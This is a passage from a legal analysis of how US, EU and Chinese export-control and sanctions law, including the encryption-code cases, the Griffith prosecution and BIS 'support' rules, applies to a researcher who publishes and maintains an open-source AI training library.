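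Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models a terrible idea but holds that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. It is much less clear what this duty would require of people who publish a training library, because any harm would come from a model that somebody else trains later.

### How the government can narrow it

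The exclusion is a regulation, and BIS has already narrowed it. Paragraph (c) of § 734.7 keeps certain gun-making files subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. BIS added the paragraph in January 2020, after litigation over whether such files are protected speech. It first covered only one category of firearms, and an amendment in April 2024 added three more. In 2025 BIS reversed most of the rule that made this change, but it kept the related edits and the new categories, which help it track exports of semi-automatic firearms and shotguns, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Reverses Biden-Era Firearms Export Control Rule* (2025). The wider version of paragraph (c) was still in force in August 2026.

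Paragraph (c) applies only to files for producing a controlled firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism). The file must also be posted on the internet in an electronic format and be ready for insertion into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment. Neither a printed book of gun drawings nor an online essay on how receivers work meets these conditions.

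BIS could write a similar paragraph for training software that is ready to run on a large cluster, but it would have difficulty specifying what the software is for. A gun file produces one kind of controlled object, while the same training framework can produce a translation model, a weather model or a model for military intelligence. BIS would first need a controlled category for the dangerous models.

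The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, temporarily added a category to the EAR, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The category excluded published weights because published technology is outside the EAR. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a closed model was also exempt if it took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published model. So if someone had released the weights of a model trained with $4\times10^{26}$ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt, including those of the publisher's competitors.

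Models built on open weights were also exempt, unless the additional training exceeded $2.5\times10^{25}$ operations or 25 per cent of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If that model had taken $4\times10^{26}$ operations, for example, a developer could have trained an open model with up to $10^{26}$ more without making the result subject to export control.

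The rule also included a warning for cloud companies. A company that helped train a model in the category for a customer based outside 18 favoured countries might have aided and abetted a violation if the customer later exported the weights without a licence. This would have been ordinary secondary liability for providing a service, and the warning was not aimed at people who had only published training code.

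Category 4E091, which covered model weights, was still listed when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule on remote access removed it. BIS now has no list entry for model weights that a paragraph on training tools could refer to. It would have to create one or define the forbidden software by its capabilities.

### Published tools in European and Chinese law

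EU export law has a similar exclusion. The General Software Note in Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation takes software "in the public domain" off the control list. The annex defines this as software made available without restrictions on its further dissemination, and adds that copyright restrictions do not count. Every open-source licence relies on copyright, so this removes a doubt that the American text leaves open. However, the note only takes software off the list. It does not mention the regulation's catch-all articles, which deal with items that are not on the list.

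The EU's AI Act also exempts some suppliers of free tools from a duty unrelated to restricted parties. Article 25(4) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make written agreements with their suppliers of tools and components, so that the providers get the information and help they need to comply. Suppliers who make tools publicly accessible under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the product is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption therefore covers a published training framework but not a published chatbot model. The act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, add that its open-source exceptions should not cover components that their makers monetise, for instance through paid technical support. This could matter to the researcher once she takes money for tuning.

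The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's open-source library into a commercial product and a defect in the library injures someone, the injured person can claim from the company but not from the volunteer. The American exclusion for published code applies to commercial activity too, so Nvidia's published frameworks fall outside the EAR just as a student's do.

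In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. If the final text keeps both provisions, a Chinese researcher could freely share a listed method that is already public, but might need a simplified licence to release a new one. Under the EAR, by contrast, publishing a training tool is enough to remove it from export control.

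## Encryption software and the argument that code is speech

Publishing software did not always exempt it from US export controls. Until 2000, anyone who wanted to post encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, generally needed a government licence. Several authors sued, arguing that computer code is speech and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its publication. They won some important rulings before the government relaxed the rules. Defenders of open AI development often cite this episode. It helps the researcher when she publishes her library, but much less once she starts working with the company.

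### From munition to public code

Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed exports of encryption under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also cover tanks and missiles, because the government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, quoted a State Department official who said that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets, including foreign militaries, terrorists and drug traffickers, hide vital information.

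In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Zimmermann had not exported anything in the ordinary sense, but in 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation under these rules into whether he had exported a munition without a licence. Federal prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without charging him, after he had spent three years under threat of prosecution. No court therefore decided whether an author is responsible when strangers carry his program across a border.

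The State Department did not restrict printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved export control of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), as BIS was then called, put it under the EAR. Government lawyers later acknowledged in *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the new rules kept largely the same licensing policy. The EAR already excluded most publicly available software, but BXA did not extend that exclusion to encryption. Posting encryption code online counted as an export unless the author took adequate precautions to keep it from reaching foreigners. The same code needed a licence on a floppy disk but not on a printed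 page, though BXA reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan.

The government then withdrew in stages:

- In January 2000 BXA let authors post encryption source code (the version that programmers write and read) without a licence, provided they emailed the government its web address or a copy.
- In October 2000, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), it extended this to object code that authors gave away without charge.
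- In January 2011, in BIS's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), the agency took most public object code out of the EAR altogether. Since anyone could already download it, BIS reasoned, the change would have no effect on export control policy.
- In March 2021 BIS dropped the email notice too, except for code that uses non-standard cryptography, which roughly means unpublished algorithms that no recognised standards body has adopted.

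Today, public encryption source code that meets these conditions is not subject to the EAR, as BIS's *Export of encryption source code and object code software* confirms. This could affect the researcher, because a library that links distant data centres may well encrypt the traffic between them. She can publish the code without notifying the US government if it uses a standard algorithm, but she may have to notify it by email if she invents her own.

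### Posting code and "knowledge"

The exception of 2000 did not authorise knowing exports to the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran. But anyone who posts code on the open web knows, in a general way, that people in Iran can download it. On a strict reading, every posting would have been a knowing export, and the exception would have been useless.

BIS dealt with this in a note to the regulation, which in *Technology and software* (2016) provided that posting encryption source code where anyone may download it "neither establishes 'knowledge' of a prohibited export" nor raises red flags that would oblige the author to find out who is downloading it. BIS concluded in its 2011 rule that a person who posts mass-market encryption software for free and anonymous download does not violate the EAR when an anonymous person anywhere in the world downloads it.

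The protection was narrow. BIS wrote it only for that paragraph on encryption source code, so it did not change what counted as knowledge elsewhere in the EAR. It also covered only posting. An author who emailed the same file to an engineer in Tehran would have known where it was going, and the note would not have protected her, even though the engineer could have downloaded the file himself.

The note was still in the regulations in August 2016, but BIS has since moved public encryption source code outside the EAR, so authors no longer need it. Published training code is also outside the EAR, because the general exclusion for published software applies whatever the author knows. The note's reasoning could still be useful to an author if BIS argued that publishing a training library was itself a form of prohibited help. She could point out that BIS once accepted, for software it considered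 far more sensitive, that publishing to everyone does not amount to knowing that a particular person will receive it. BIS could answer that it accepted this only for encryption.

### Technical assistance and "mere teaching"

BXA kept a separate control on technical assistance while it eased its controls on encryption code. In the 2001 text of the Export Administration Regulations' *Part 744*, § 744.9 required US persons to get BXA's authorisation before giving foreigners technical assistance, including training, "with the intent to aid a foreign person" in developing or manufacturing controlled encryption outside the United States.

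The section required intent as well as knowledge. A lecturer may know that someone in the audience will write encryption software without lecturing for that purpose. BXA also said that the "mere teaching or discussion" of cryptography would not by itself establish intent, even with foreigners present. It gave academic settings as an example, and in October 2000 it added the work of groups that develop technical standards.

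Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer whose lawsuit led to the Ninth Circuit's decision, still objected to § 744.9. He attacked it in *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2002) under the heading "Prohibition of Collaboration at Scientific Conferences". The Department of Justice replied in *Defendants' Reply to Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2002) that the EAR left academics free to discuss encryption at conferences at home or abroad. But it refused to agree in advance to exempt everything he might do at a conference, since it could not know what that would be.

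Both sides had a point. Giving a talk was clearly safe, and designing a product for a foreign firm clearly needed permission. But suppose the speaker spends an hour after the talk fixing a foreign colleague's program. That is more than mere discussion, and she certainly means to help him. The regulation did not say how much of this help was allowed, though a lot of scientific collaboration consists of it.

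The prohibition in § 744.9 did not apply to a US person who was entitled to export the software to the foreigner receiving the help. After January 2000, anyone could export public encryption source code to most countries without a licence. An author could therefore argue that she was also free to help foreigners use the code she had published.

Under today's rules, the exclusion for published software covers a training library, but the controls on US persons can apply to help with it, whether or not the library itself is controlled. In that respect, an encryption author in 2001 may have had more freedom to answer questions about her own public code than a training library's author has now.

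BIS later removed the rule on technical assistance, and § 744.9 now deals with certain cameras. The old rule still shows how a government can restrict directed help without restricting publication. If a similar rule had covered training software, the researcher could have published the library, and explained it at a conference attended by the company's staff, without breaking the rule. Tuning it under contract would have needed authorisation, because the contract exists to help the company build its system. Whether she could merge the patch and answer the engineer's bug reports would have depended on why she did it. She might fix a fault that any user could hit without meaning to help him in particular, but advice that only he could use would be harder to defend.

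### Three lawsuits

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption algorithms. The department said the book needed no licence. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition.

Karn sued, and in March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge assumed that the code on the disk was speech but found that the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. He applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about burning a draft card. Under that test, a rule that restricts speech only incidentally is valid if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 1997 the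 appeals court sent the case back because the Commerce Department had taken over encryption export controls, and the rule changes of 2000 ended the practical dispute.

Bernstein's challenge was more successful. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper, two programs in C and a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. He sued in February 1995, and a few months later the department conceded that it did not restrict the paper. The district court ruled in his favour under the munitions rules in 1996 and under the Commerce rules in 1997. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed, two to one.

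The majority reasoned that source code is expression because people write it for other people to read, even though few can read it, and cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code also operates a machine. The judges answered that this argument would strip protection from anything with "even one drop" of direct functionality, which could include speech itself, since computers would soon obey spoken commands.

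The court then considered the licensing requirement. A rule that requires official permission before someone speaks is a prior restraint, and US courts are more hostile to this than to almost any other limit on speech. BXA's officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave no more specific criterion. They had to decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but the President had no deadline, and the applicant could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority held that a licensing system with so much discretion and so few safeguards was unconstitutional.

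The court also stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code. The government had not argued that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, one of the few grounds that can justify a prior restraint. Snuffle was also a very academic example. Its source code ran to fewer than four printed pages and omitted a component it needed to encrypt anything. Bernstein had written it partly to show that the export rules were absurd, because they controlled encryption but not the component he could build it from.

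The dissenting judge, T. G. Nelson, thought the majority was wrong to treat encryption source code as speech, because it is mainly a tool. He accepted that academics discuss source code, but thought most people who download encryption software want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in what the author is expressing. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but not that they were invalid for everyone. The third judge, Bright, joined the majority but acknowledged that Nelson's view had some force.

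According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the 1999 opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel, then sent the case back to the district court in April 2000 because the rules had changed. Bernstein continued the suit, arguing that even the relaxed rules were too burdensome. In July 2003 the district judge who had twice ruled for him found that he lacked standing to sue, meaning that he had not shown that the rules would actually harm him. On his website, cr.yp.to, Bernstein instead says that the government backed away from its regulations at a hearing in October 2002 and that the court then dismissed the case as unripe. People often cite the 1999 opinion as though it had settled that code is speech, although the Ninth Circuit withdrew it within five months.

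The ruling that survived came from Ohio, where Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show his students how computers work. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that he might not be allowed to admit foreign students to the course. BXA classified four of his five programs as controlled. It let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but told him an electronic version would need a licence if it contained the controlled code. The district court ruled against him because it thought the function of encryption code overshadowed its expressive side.

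In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed the district court's decision and held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They said that a court should consider what code does when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh the author's interest. The government would have to show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce the harm "in a direct and material way". The judges did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional, and returned the case to the district judge to consider under the new rules.

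A year later, in *Universal v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, affirmed an order that barred a website from posting a program for decrypting DVDs or from linking to other sites that offered it. The judges accepted that the program was speech but upheld the order because it was aimed at what the program did.

The encryption cases were all about licences, and none decided whether an author is civilly or criminally liable for what somebody later does with published code. The First Amendment also limits that kind of liability, but doesn't rule it out. In 1997, in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a federal appeals court allowed the relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book. A researcher who publishes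 a general training library for anyone to use is in a very different position, but the case shows that her purpose could matter even if her code is speech.

### Help given to one group

The Supreme Court's most relevant decision is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which did not involve software. American activists wanted to work with two foreign groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers. They planned, for example, to teach the Kurdish group to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations. A federal statute makes it a crime to give such organisations material support, which includes training, expert advice and services.

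The activists' help would have consisted entirely of speech about lawful activities, but the Court ruled against them six to three. It refused to treat the statute as a mere regulation of conduct because the activists would break it by communicating, so it applied a more demanding test than the one from the draft-card case. The majority found that the statute met this test. It accepted that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and lends it legitimacy, and it deferred heavily to Congress and the executive on a question of national security.

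The Court upheld the statute partly because, in its reading, the law covered only help that people give in coordination with a designated group or under its direction. Americans could still say, write and publish whatever they liked about the group on their own initiative. The majority also read the statute as forbidding advice that draws on specialised knowledge, but not advice that draws only on general knowledge. In dissent, Justice Breyer would have required the government to prove that the activists knew or intended that their help would further the group's unlawful acts.

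The distinction between independent and coordinated speech fits the researcher's situation well. Publishing the library is independent speech, since she does it on her own initiative and addresses it to everyone. Tuning it under contract is coordinated, since she gives one client specialised advice at its direction. The patch is harder to classify because she accepted code from the company's engineer, which involved some coordination, but she took no instructions and the result is a public release. Her answers to his bug reports look more like coordinated help as they become more specific to his machines. Running the server barely raises a question about speech, since she would be operating equipment.

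After *Holder*, a researcher can't defend her work for the company just by saying that she only gave it information. But the decision does not show that Congress could treat the company as it treats a terrorist group. Congress had found that designated terrorist organisations are so tainted by their crimes that any contribution to them furthers those crimes. It would be hard to make that finding about a company on the Entity List that also sells translation software, and the Court said that it was not deciding harder cases.

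### Gun files

The closest later parallel to the encryption cases involved digital files for making guns. In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for a pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The State Department told the company to take them down while officials decided whether it needed a licence, and the company sued, making the same argument as Bernstein.

In 2016 the federal appeals court for Texas refused to order the department to let the files back online while the case continued. It held that the possible damage to national security outweighed the temporary harm to the company's speech, and it did not decide whether the company was likely to win. The court reasoned that mistakenly allowing the files online could do permanent harm because foreigners would keep any they downloaded, though the fact that nobody can recall a published file is usually an argument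 for leaving publishers alone. One judge, Edith Jones, dissented and called the department's action a serious prior restraint.

The State Department settled with Defense Distributed in 2018 and agreed to let it publish its gun files. Several states sued to stop this, and a judge in Seattle blocked the change because the department had not followed the proper procedure. When the government moved most such files to the Commerce Department in 2020, the states sued again, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had not given courts the power to review that decision. None of these federal export cases settled whether a gun file is speech. Instead, Commerce has a narrow rule, § 734.7(c), for files that are ready to feed into a machine. New Jersey had meanwhile made it a crime to distribute such files to people without a manufacturer's licence, and Defense Distributed challenged that law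 too.

These cases suggest that courts give more weight to what code does, as opposed to what it expresses, when the product is obviously dangerous and the user has little left to do. A person with a gun file and the right machine can make a gun in a few hours, but someone who downloads the researcher's training library still needs data, skilled staff and hundreds of chips or more, and the resulting model may be harmless.

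### Model weights

In AI, the argument has mostly been about model weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in Lawfare in April 2024 that the judges in the encryption cases were persuaded because people read source code. Weights, in his view, are in effect instructions for a machine, and nobody learns anything by reading billions of numbers. In July, Michel Paradis replied in Lawfare that rules aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass.

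Whether model weights are protected speech was still unsettled in 2026. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, examined the question as a conflict between a model's functional and expressive sides. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argued for protecting what models produce, which is a separate question because an unprotected machine can produce protected text. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered it unclear whether weights are speech but argued that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

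Vagle's advice is sensible, because even a court that doubts whether weights are speech may dislike an arbitrary licensing system. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the Trump administration's AI framework as a de facto licensing system for models. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If officials used a system like that to decide who may publish source code, a judge who followed the withdrawn Bernstein opinion would fault it for much the same reasons as the 1996 rules, because it would give officials wide discretion and authors no clear criteria.

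A researcher who open-sources a training library has a stronger argument that her work is speech than a company that releases model weights. Her library is source code with comments and documentation, which other researchers read to learn how the method works. If courts rule that weights are not speech, that would not settle whether the code that trained them is.

### How well the analogy fits training tools

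Advocates of freeing encryption code argued that published code cannot be recalled, that foreigners can get equivalents elsewhere, that code expresses ideas, and that the good uses outweigh the bad. People now make the same claims about AI tools.

Like PGP, a training library cannot be recalled once it is published, but an old copy becomes less useful sooner. A sound encryption algorithm can stay useful for decades with little change. Training software needs constant work to support new chips and model designs and to fix faults that appear on larger clusters. A company with good engineers can maintain its own copy, but that takes time. The researcher's help after publication, such as merging the patch that makes every new release run on the company's chips, is therefore more useful to the company than equivalent help would have been to a foreign user of PGP.

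Whether foreigners have equivalents depends on the tool and the date. Foreign equivalents were clearly a concern for encryption by October 2000, since BXA presented its changes partly as a way to keep US companies competitive after the European Union had relaxed its own rules. They are a similar concern for a widely used training framework, but not for a new method that only one group has worked out, at least for a while.

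The claim that code is expressive carries over best. Machine learning researchers routinely publish code alongside their papers, because the papers leave out details that decide whether a method works. But the library is not much like Snuffle. Bernstein's four pages could not encrypt anything on their own, while her library is a working product with example settings. Most people who download it probably want to train models and will never read it closely, so Judge Nelson's objection would apply fully to them. Compiled files have an even weaker claim to protection, since the Ninth Circuit's majority left object code aside. The settings that she works out for the company under contract are barely expressive, because they are a private list of numbers that configures one customer's machines.

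Encryption had an especially favourable balance of uses. The Ninth Circuit's majority stressed that people increasingly relied on electronic communication, which exposed their calls, emails and card numbers to eavesdroppers, and that secure encryption might restore some of the privacy they had lost. Export controls also made encryption less useful to Americans with friends or customers abroad, because two people need compatible software to exchange a secret message. Few people will ever use a distributed training library directly. Its benefits are real, but they reach the public through universities and smaller companies that can train models they could not otherwise afford. The harm is just as indirect, since it depends on what some later model does. The good may outweigh the bad here as well, but the example of encryption does not establish that.

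### Software that needs scarce chips

Encryption software runs on any computer. In the 1990s the government could not have kept computers away from everyone whose messages it wanted to read, so it tried to control the software instead. It could no longer do that once PGP was on the internet. Large-scale AI training, by contrast, needs large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can restrict.

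This gives the researcher a better legal argument than Karn or Bernstein had. Under the draft-card test, a court asks whether a rule restricts more speech than it needs to, and she can argue that the government already has a way to limit dangerous training without restricting publication. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the government would have to show that requiring a licence for training code would directly and materially reduce a real harm. Some steps would separate her code from that harm, and the government could intervene at each one.

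But scarce chips also make software more valuable. A company that cannot buy more chips gains far more from using its existing chips efficiently than a company with plenty of computers gains from slightly faster encryption. If an efficiency technique cuts the chip time for a training run by a fifth, the same chips can do a quarter more training, since $1/0.8=1.25$. A company that rents 760 H100s, about the number at which § 744.24 begins to apply, would get the work of 950. A low-communication library can also let it combine several smaller clusters. So the government can credibly argue that withholding such software would make a difference, which it could hardly argue about encryption by the late 1990s.

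The government would still have to explain why it should restrict the software and not the chips. If the company is getting too much computing power, officials can lower the threshold or investigate whoever rents it the chips, without requiring anyone to get permission to publish. The government would have a better case for a publication rule if the company trained entirely on chips made in China, where US controls have little reach. A court would then have to decide whether withholding the library in the United States would slow the company down, or whether the company could rebuild the method from the paper.

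## What counts as helping a restricted party

A researcher who is free to publish her library can still break US law by helping someone use it. OFAC's sanctions depend mainly on who receives the help, so an American may not provide services to a sanctioned person or country, even to fix a harmless program. BIS's export rules on help depend mainly on its purpose. They restrict American support for weapons of mass destruction and for the military intelligence of certain countries, and they can apply even when no controlled goods or software change hands.

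OFAC's rules do not currently apply to the Chinese company in the hypothetical, but they matter to the researcher because OFAC could list the company at any time. Virgil Griffith's prosecution, the best-known American one for giving technical advice, was also a sanctions case.

### Services and facilitation

The US sanctions on North Korea ban many kinds of help. Trial judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order* (2021) in Griffith's case sets out the rules. An executive order of March 2016 forbids US persons, wherever they are, to export goods, services or technology to the country. OFAC's regulations mention legal, accounting, transport and public relations services, among others, but do not define "services".

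The order also bans facilitation, so a US person may not approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreign person's transaction if she could not lawfully carry it out herself. For example, an American maintainer who knows that she may not answer a question from a programmer in Pyongyang might ask a colleague in Brazil to answer it. He may be breaking no law that applies to him, but she has probably facilitated a prohibited service, because she could not lawfully have provided it herself.

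Facilitation is broader than ordinary secondary liability, which requires someone else to commit a legal wrong. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions, also has an ordinary accomplice rule, which punishes anyone who wilfully aids or abets a violation.

### The exemption for informational materials

In 1988 Congress exempted "informational materials" from the President's sanctions powers. The amendment's non-exhaustive list includes publications, films, photographs, compact disks and artworks. In 1994 Congress broadened the exemption to cover information in any format or medium.

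OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. Under its regulations, the exemption does not cover:

- material that is not "fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction;
- substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement of material;
- marketing and business consulting services.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this reading in 2011 in *United States v. Amirnazmi*, a case about Iran. It distinguished materials that are "widely circulated in a standardized format" from those that are "bespoke".

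A library in a public repository fits the first description well, since it exists before any particular user arrives and everyone gets the same files. Settings that the researcher works out for one customer are bespoke. A new release with a feature that a sanctioned user requested is harder to classify. The file is finished and available to anyone by the time the user downloads it, but the researcher did the work because the user asked. If the transaction began with the request, the code did not exist at that point, so the exemption would not cover it.

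### United States v. Griffith

Griffith, an American with a doctorate in computation and neural systems, lived in Singapore and worked as a senior researcher for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency Ethereum. From early 2018 he wanted to set up an Ethereum node, one of the computers that run the network, in North Korea. Prosecutors cited a text message he sent a colleague saying this would "help them circumvent the current sanctions".

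In January 2019 Griffith asked the State Department for permission to attend a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang. He said he would speak about how blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, could be used in business and to fight corruption. The department refused. He then sent his CV and passport to North Korea's mission to the United Nations in Manhattan, which gave him a visa. According to Just Security's *Recent North Korea Sanctions Arrest Raises Questions About Free Speech Rights*, he travelled through China. The conference took place on 23 and 24 April, and he spoke to about 100 North Koreans.

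On his return he reported the trip himself at the US embassy in Singapore. He answered the FBI's questions three times that year and handed over his phone at the last interview. Later in November 2019 the authorities arrested him at Los Angeles airport. In January 2020 a grand jury indicted him for conspiring to violate IEEPA by providing services to North Korea without approval.

Griffith's lawyers said that his talk had covered basic facts that anyone could find with a Google search. The government said that North Korean officials had approved the topics in advance, that much of the discussion was about laundering money and evading sanctions, and that Griffith had drawn diagrams on a whiteboard and taken questions.

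On 27 January 2021, Judge Castel refused Griffith's request to dismiss the case. Griffith had argued that he provided no service because North Korea paid him nothing, relying on a 2004 appeals ruling that described a service as something useful done for a fee. Castel instead followed *United States v. Banki* (2012), in which the same appeals court rejected a fee requirement because it would have let anyone help Iranian companies for free. In Castel's view, "services" covers useful labour or human effort, paid or not. This definition includes most of the help that open-source developers give one another.

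Griffith also relied on the exemption for informational materials. He argued that a talk made up entirely of public information was exempt, whether or not he had adapted it to his audience. Castel left it to a jury to decide what the talk contained. He also "provisionally" accepted OFAC's position that the exemption covers only finished material, because the statute was not clear enough to rule out deferring to the agency. That part of the ruling may be less secure since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), in which the Supreme Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies merely because a statute is ambiguous. A future defendant could ask a court to interpret the exemption independently.

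Finally, Castel rejected the argument that the charge violated Griffith's right to free speech, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Speaking of blockchain technology*. He held only that the government could try to prove at trial that the presentation was a prohibited service, although the law firm writes that he found it to be one.

Griffith pleaded guilty later in 2021 to one count of conspiracy, which carried a maximum of 20 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Citizen Pleads Guilty*. In April 2022 Castel sentenced him to 63 months in prison and fined him $100,000. Prosecutors also charged Alejandro Cao de Benós and Christopher Emms, two Europeans who had organised the conference with Griffith and were then at large, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two European Citizens Charged*.

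Griffith's conviction does not show that explaining public information to a sanctioned audience is always a crime. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions Sentenced*, he tailored his presentations to the audience, knew he was violating sanctions, and later tried to recruit other Americans and to arrange cryptocurrency transfers between the two Koreas. Prosecutors would find it much harder to convict a lecturer who had done none of this. Still, after Castel's ruling, a speaker who only repeated what was online may have to prove that to a jury. Griffith would have had a much stronger claim to the exemption if he had posted the same lecture publicly online, without traveling or taking questions from officials.

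### Patches from a sanctioned company

Open-source developers receive patches from strangers, and the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) gives the most detailed public advice on what to do when the stranger works for a company on OFAC's SDN List. OFAC had given no clear guidance on open source, so the foundation inferred the rules from how the agency had applied sanctions elsewhere.

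OFAC appears to treat open-source code as exempt informational material, so a maintainer may receive existing code from a sanctioned company's engineer. If he sends an unsolicited fix for a memory bug, she may judge it on its merits, modify it and merge it, but she should not discuss it with him. The Linux Foundation warns that diagnosing his problem or helping him improve the patch would probably be a service to his employer.

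A maintainer may therefore use the contributor's patch but may not reply with useful comments. This follows from OFAC's rules, because the code is finished before it reaches her, whereas any advice she writes back is new and written for the contributor. The foundation's permission to modify the patch is a little harder to reconcile with those rules, because OFAC does not exempt the "alteration or enhancement" of informational materials. Presumably the maintainer may modify it because she is improving her own project, not providing the sanctioned company with an editing service.

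The foundation is stricter about code that serves the sanctioned company's own products. If one of the company's engineers contributes a driver that makes the company's processor work with the project, the foundation says accepting it "would likely be an issue".

This is hard to reconcile with the foundation's advice on the memory bug. The driver is also existing code that nobody requested and that arrives without discussion. The difference must be what the maintainer does for the company by accepting it. Her official version now supports the company's product, and if the project keeps the driver, somebody will have to keep it working. That could be a service even if she never writes to the engineer. The opposing argument is that the exemption depends on the kind of material, not on who profits from it. Without a ruling from OFAC, a foundation that advises many volunteers has good reason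 to prefer the cautious view, but that view is not obviously right.

The foundation sees the same problem if the sanctioned company submits the driver through someone else, such as a paid developer in another country. It describes a common pattern in which a project blocks a contribution and then receives an almost identical patch from another account.

Some projects also require contributors to sign an intellectual property agreement covering their code. OFAC's sanctions bar contracts with listed parties, so such a project cannot accept even the harmless memory fix from a sanctioned engineer. A project without such an agreement may be able to merge it.

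The foundation stresses that these problems are uncommon and that developers should not overreact. If OFAC listed the hypothetical company, the engineer's patch for its chips would closely match the foundation's driver example.

### "Support" under the export rules

BIS defines support in § 744.6 of the EAR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*. A US person needs a licence to support work on nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or plants for making chemical-weapons ingredients, with some variation by country. US persons also need a licence to support a military-intelligence use or user in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few heavily embargoed countries, and BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial. Military-intelligence users are, roughly, the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces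 or national guard.

A US person may not support one of these uses or users by shipping an item that is outside the EAR from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, or facilitating either, if she knows it will serve that use or user. "Facilitating" here covers only the movement of items, so it is narrower than facilitation in sanctions law. The broadest form of support is "performing any contract, service, or employment" that she knows "may assist or benefit" the use or user.

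The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deliberately made this definition broad. In January 2021 it added military intelligence to the section and replaced the test of whether an activity "will directly assist" the forbidden use with whether it "will support" that use (BIS, 2021). The current definition, which includes the words "may assist or benefit", is at least as broad. The help does not have to be large, paid or connected to any export, though what the person must know is a separate question.

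Support does not depend on anyone else breaking the law. An American who tunes a Chinese military-intelligence agency's software without a licence violates the EAR, even if the agency is training a model on Chinese chips, which is not itself a violation.

The ordinary accomplice rule, § 764.2, covers aiding and abetting a violation of the EAR. BIS has explained that it also applies to people, American or foreign, who facilitate certain exports that lack a required licence. Liability under this rule depends on someone else's conduct. If a smuggler is about to ship restricted chips to the company and the researcher helps arrange the delivery, she may be an accomplice. If the chips have already arrived and she tunes her library for them, it is harder to say that she helped with the export. She could still be liable, however, because the EAR separately prohibit servicing an item while knowing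 that someone exported it illegally.

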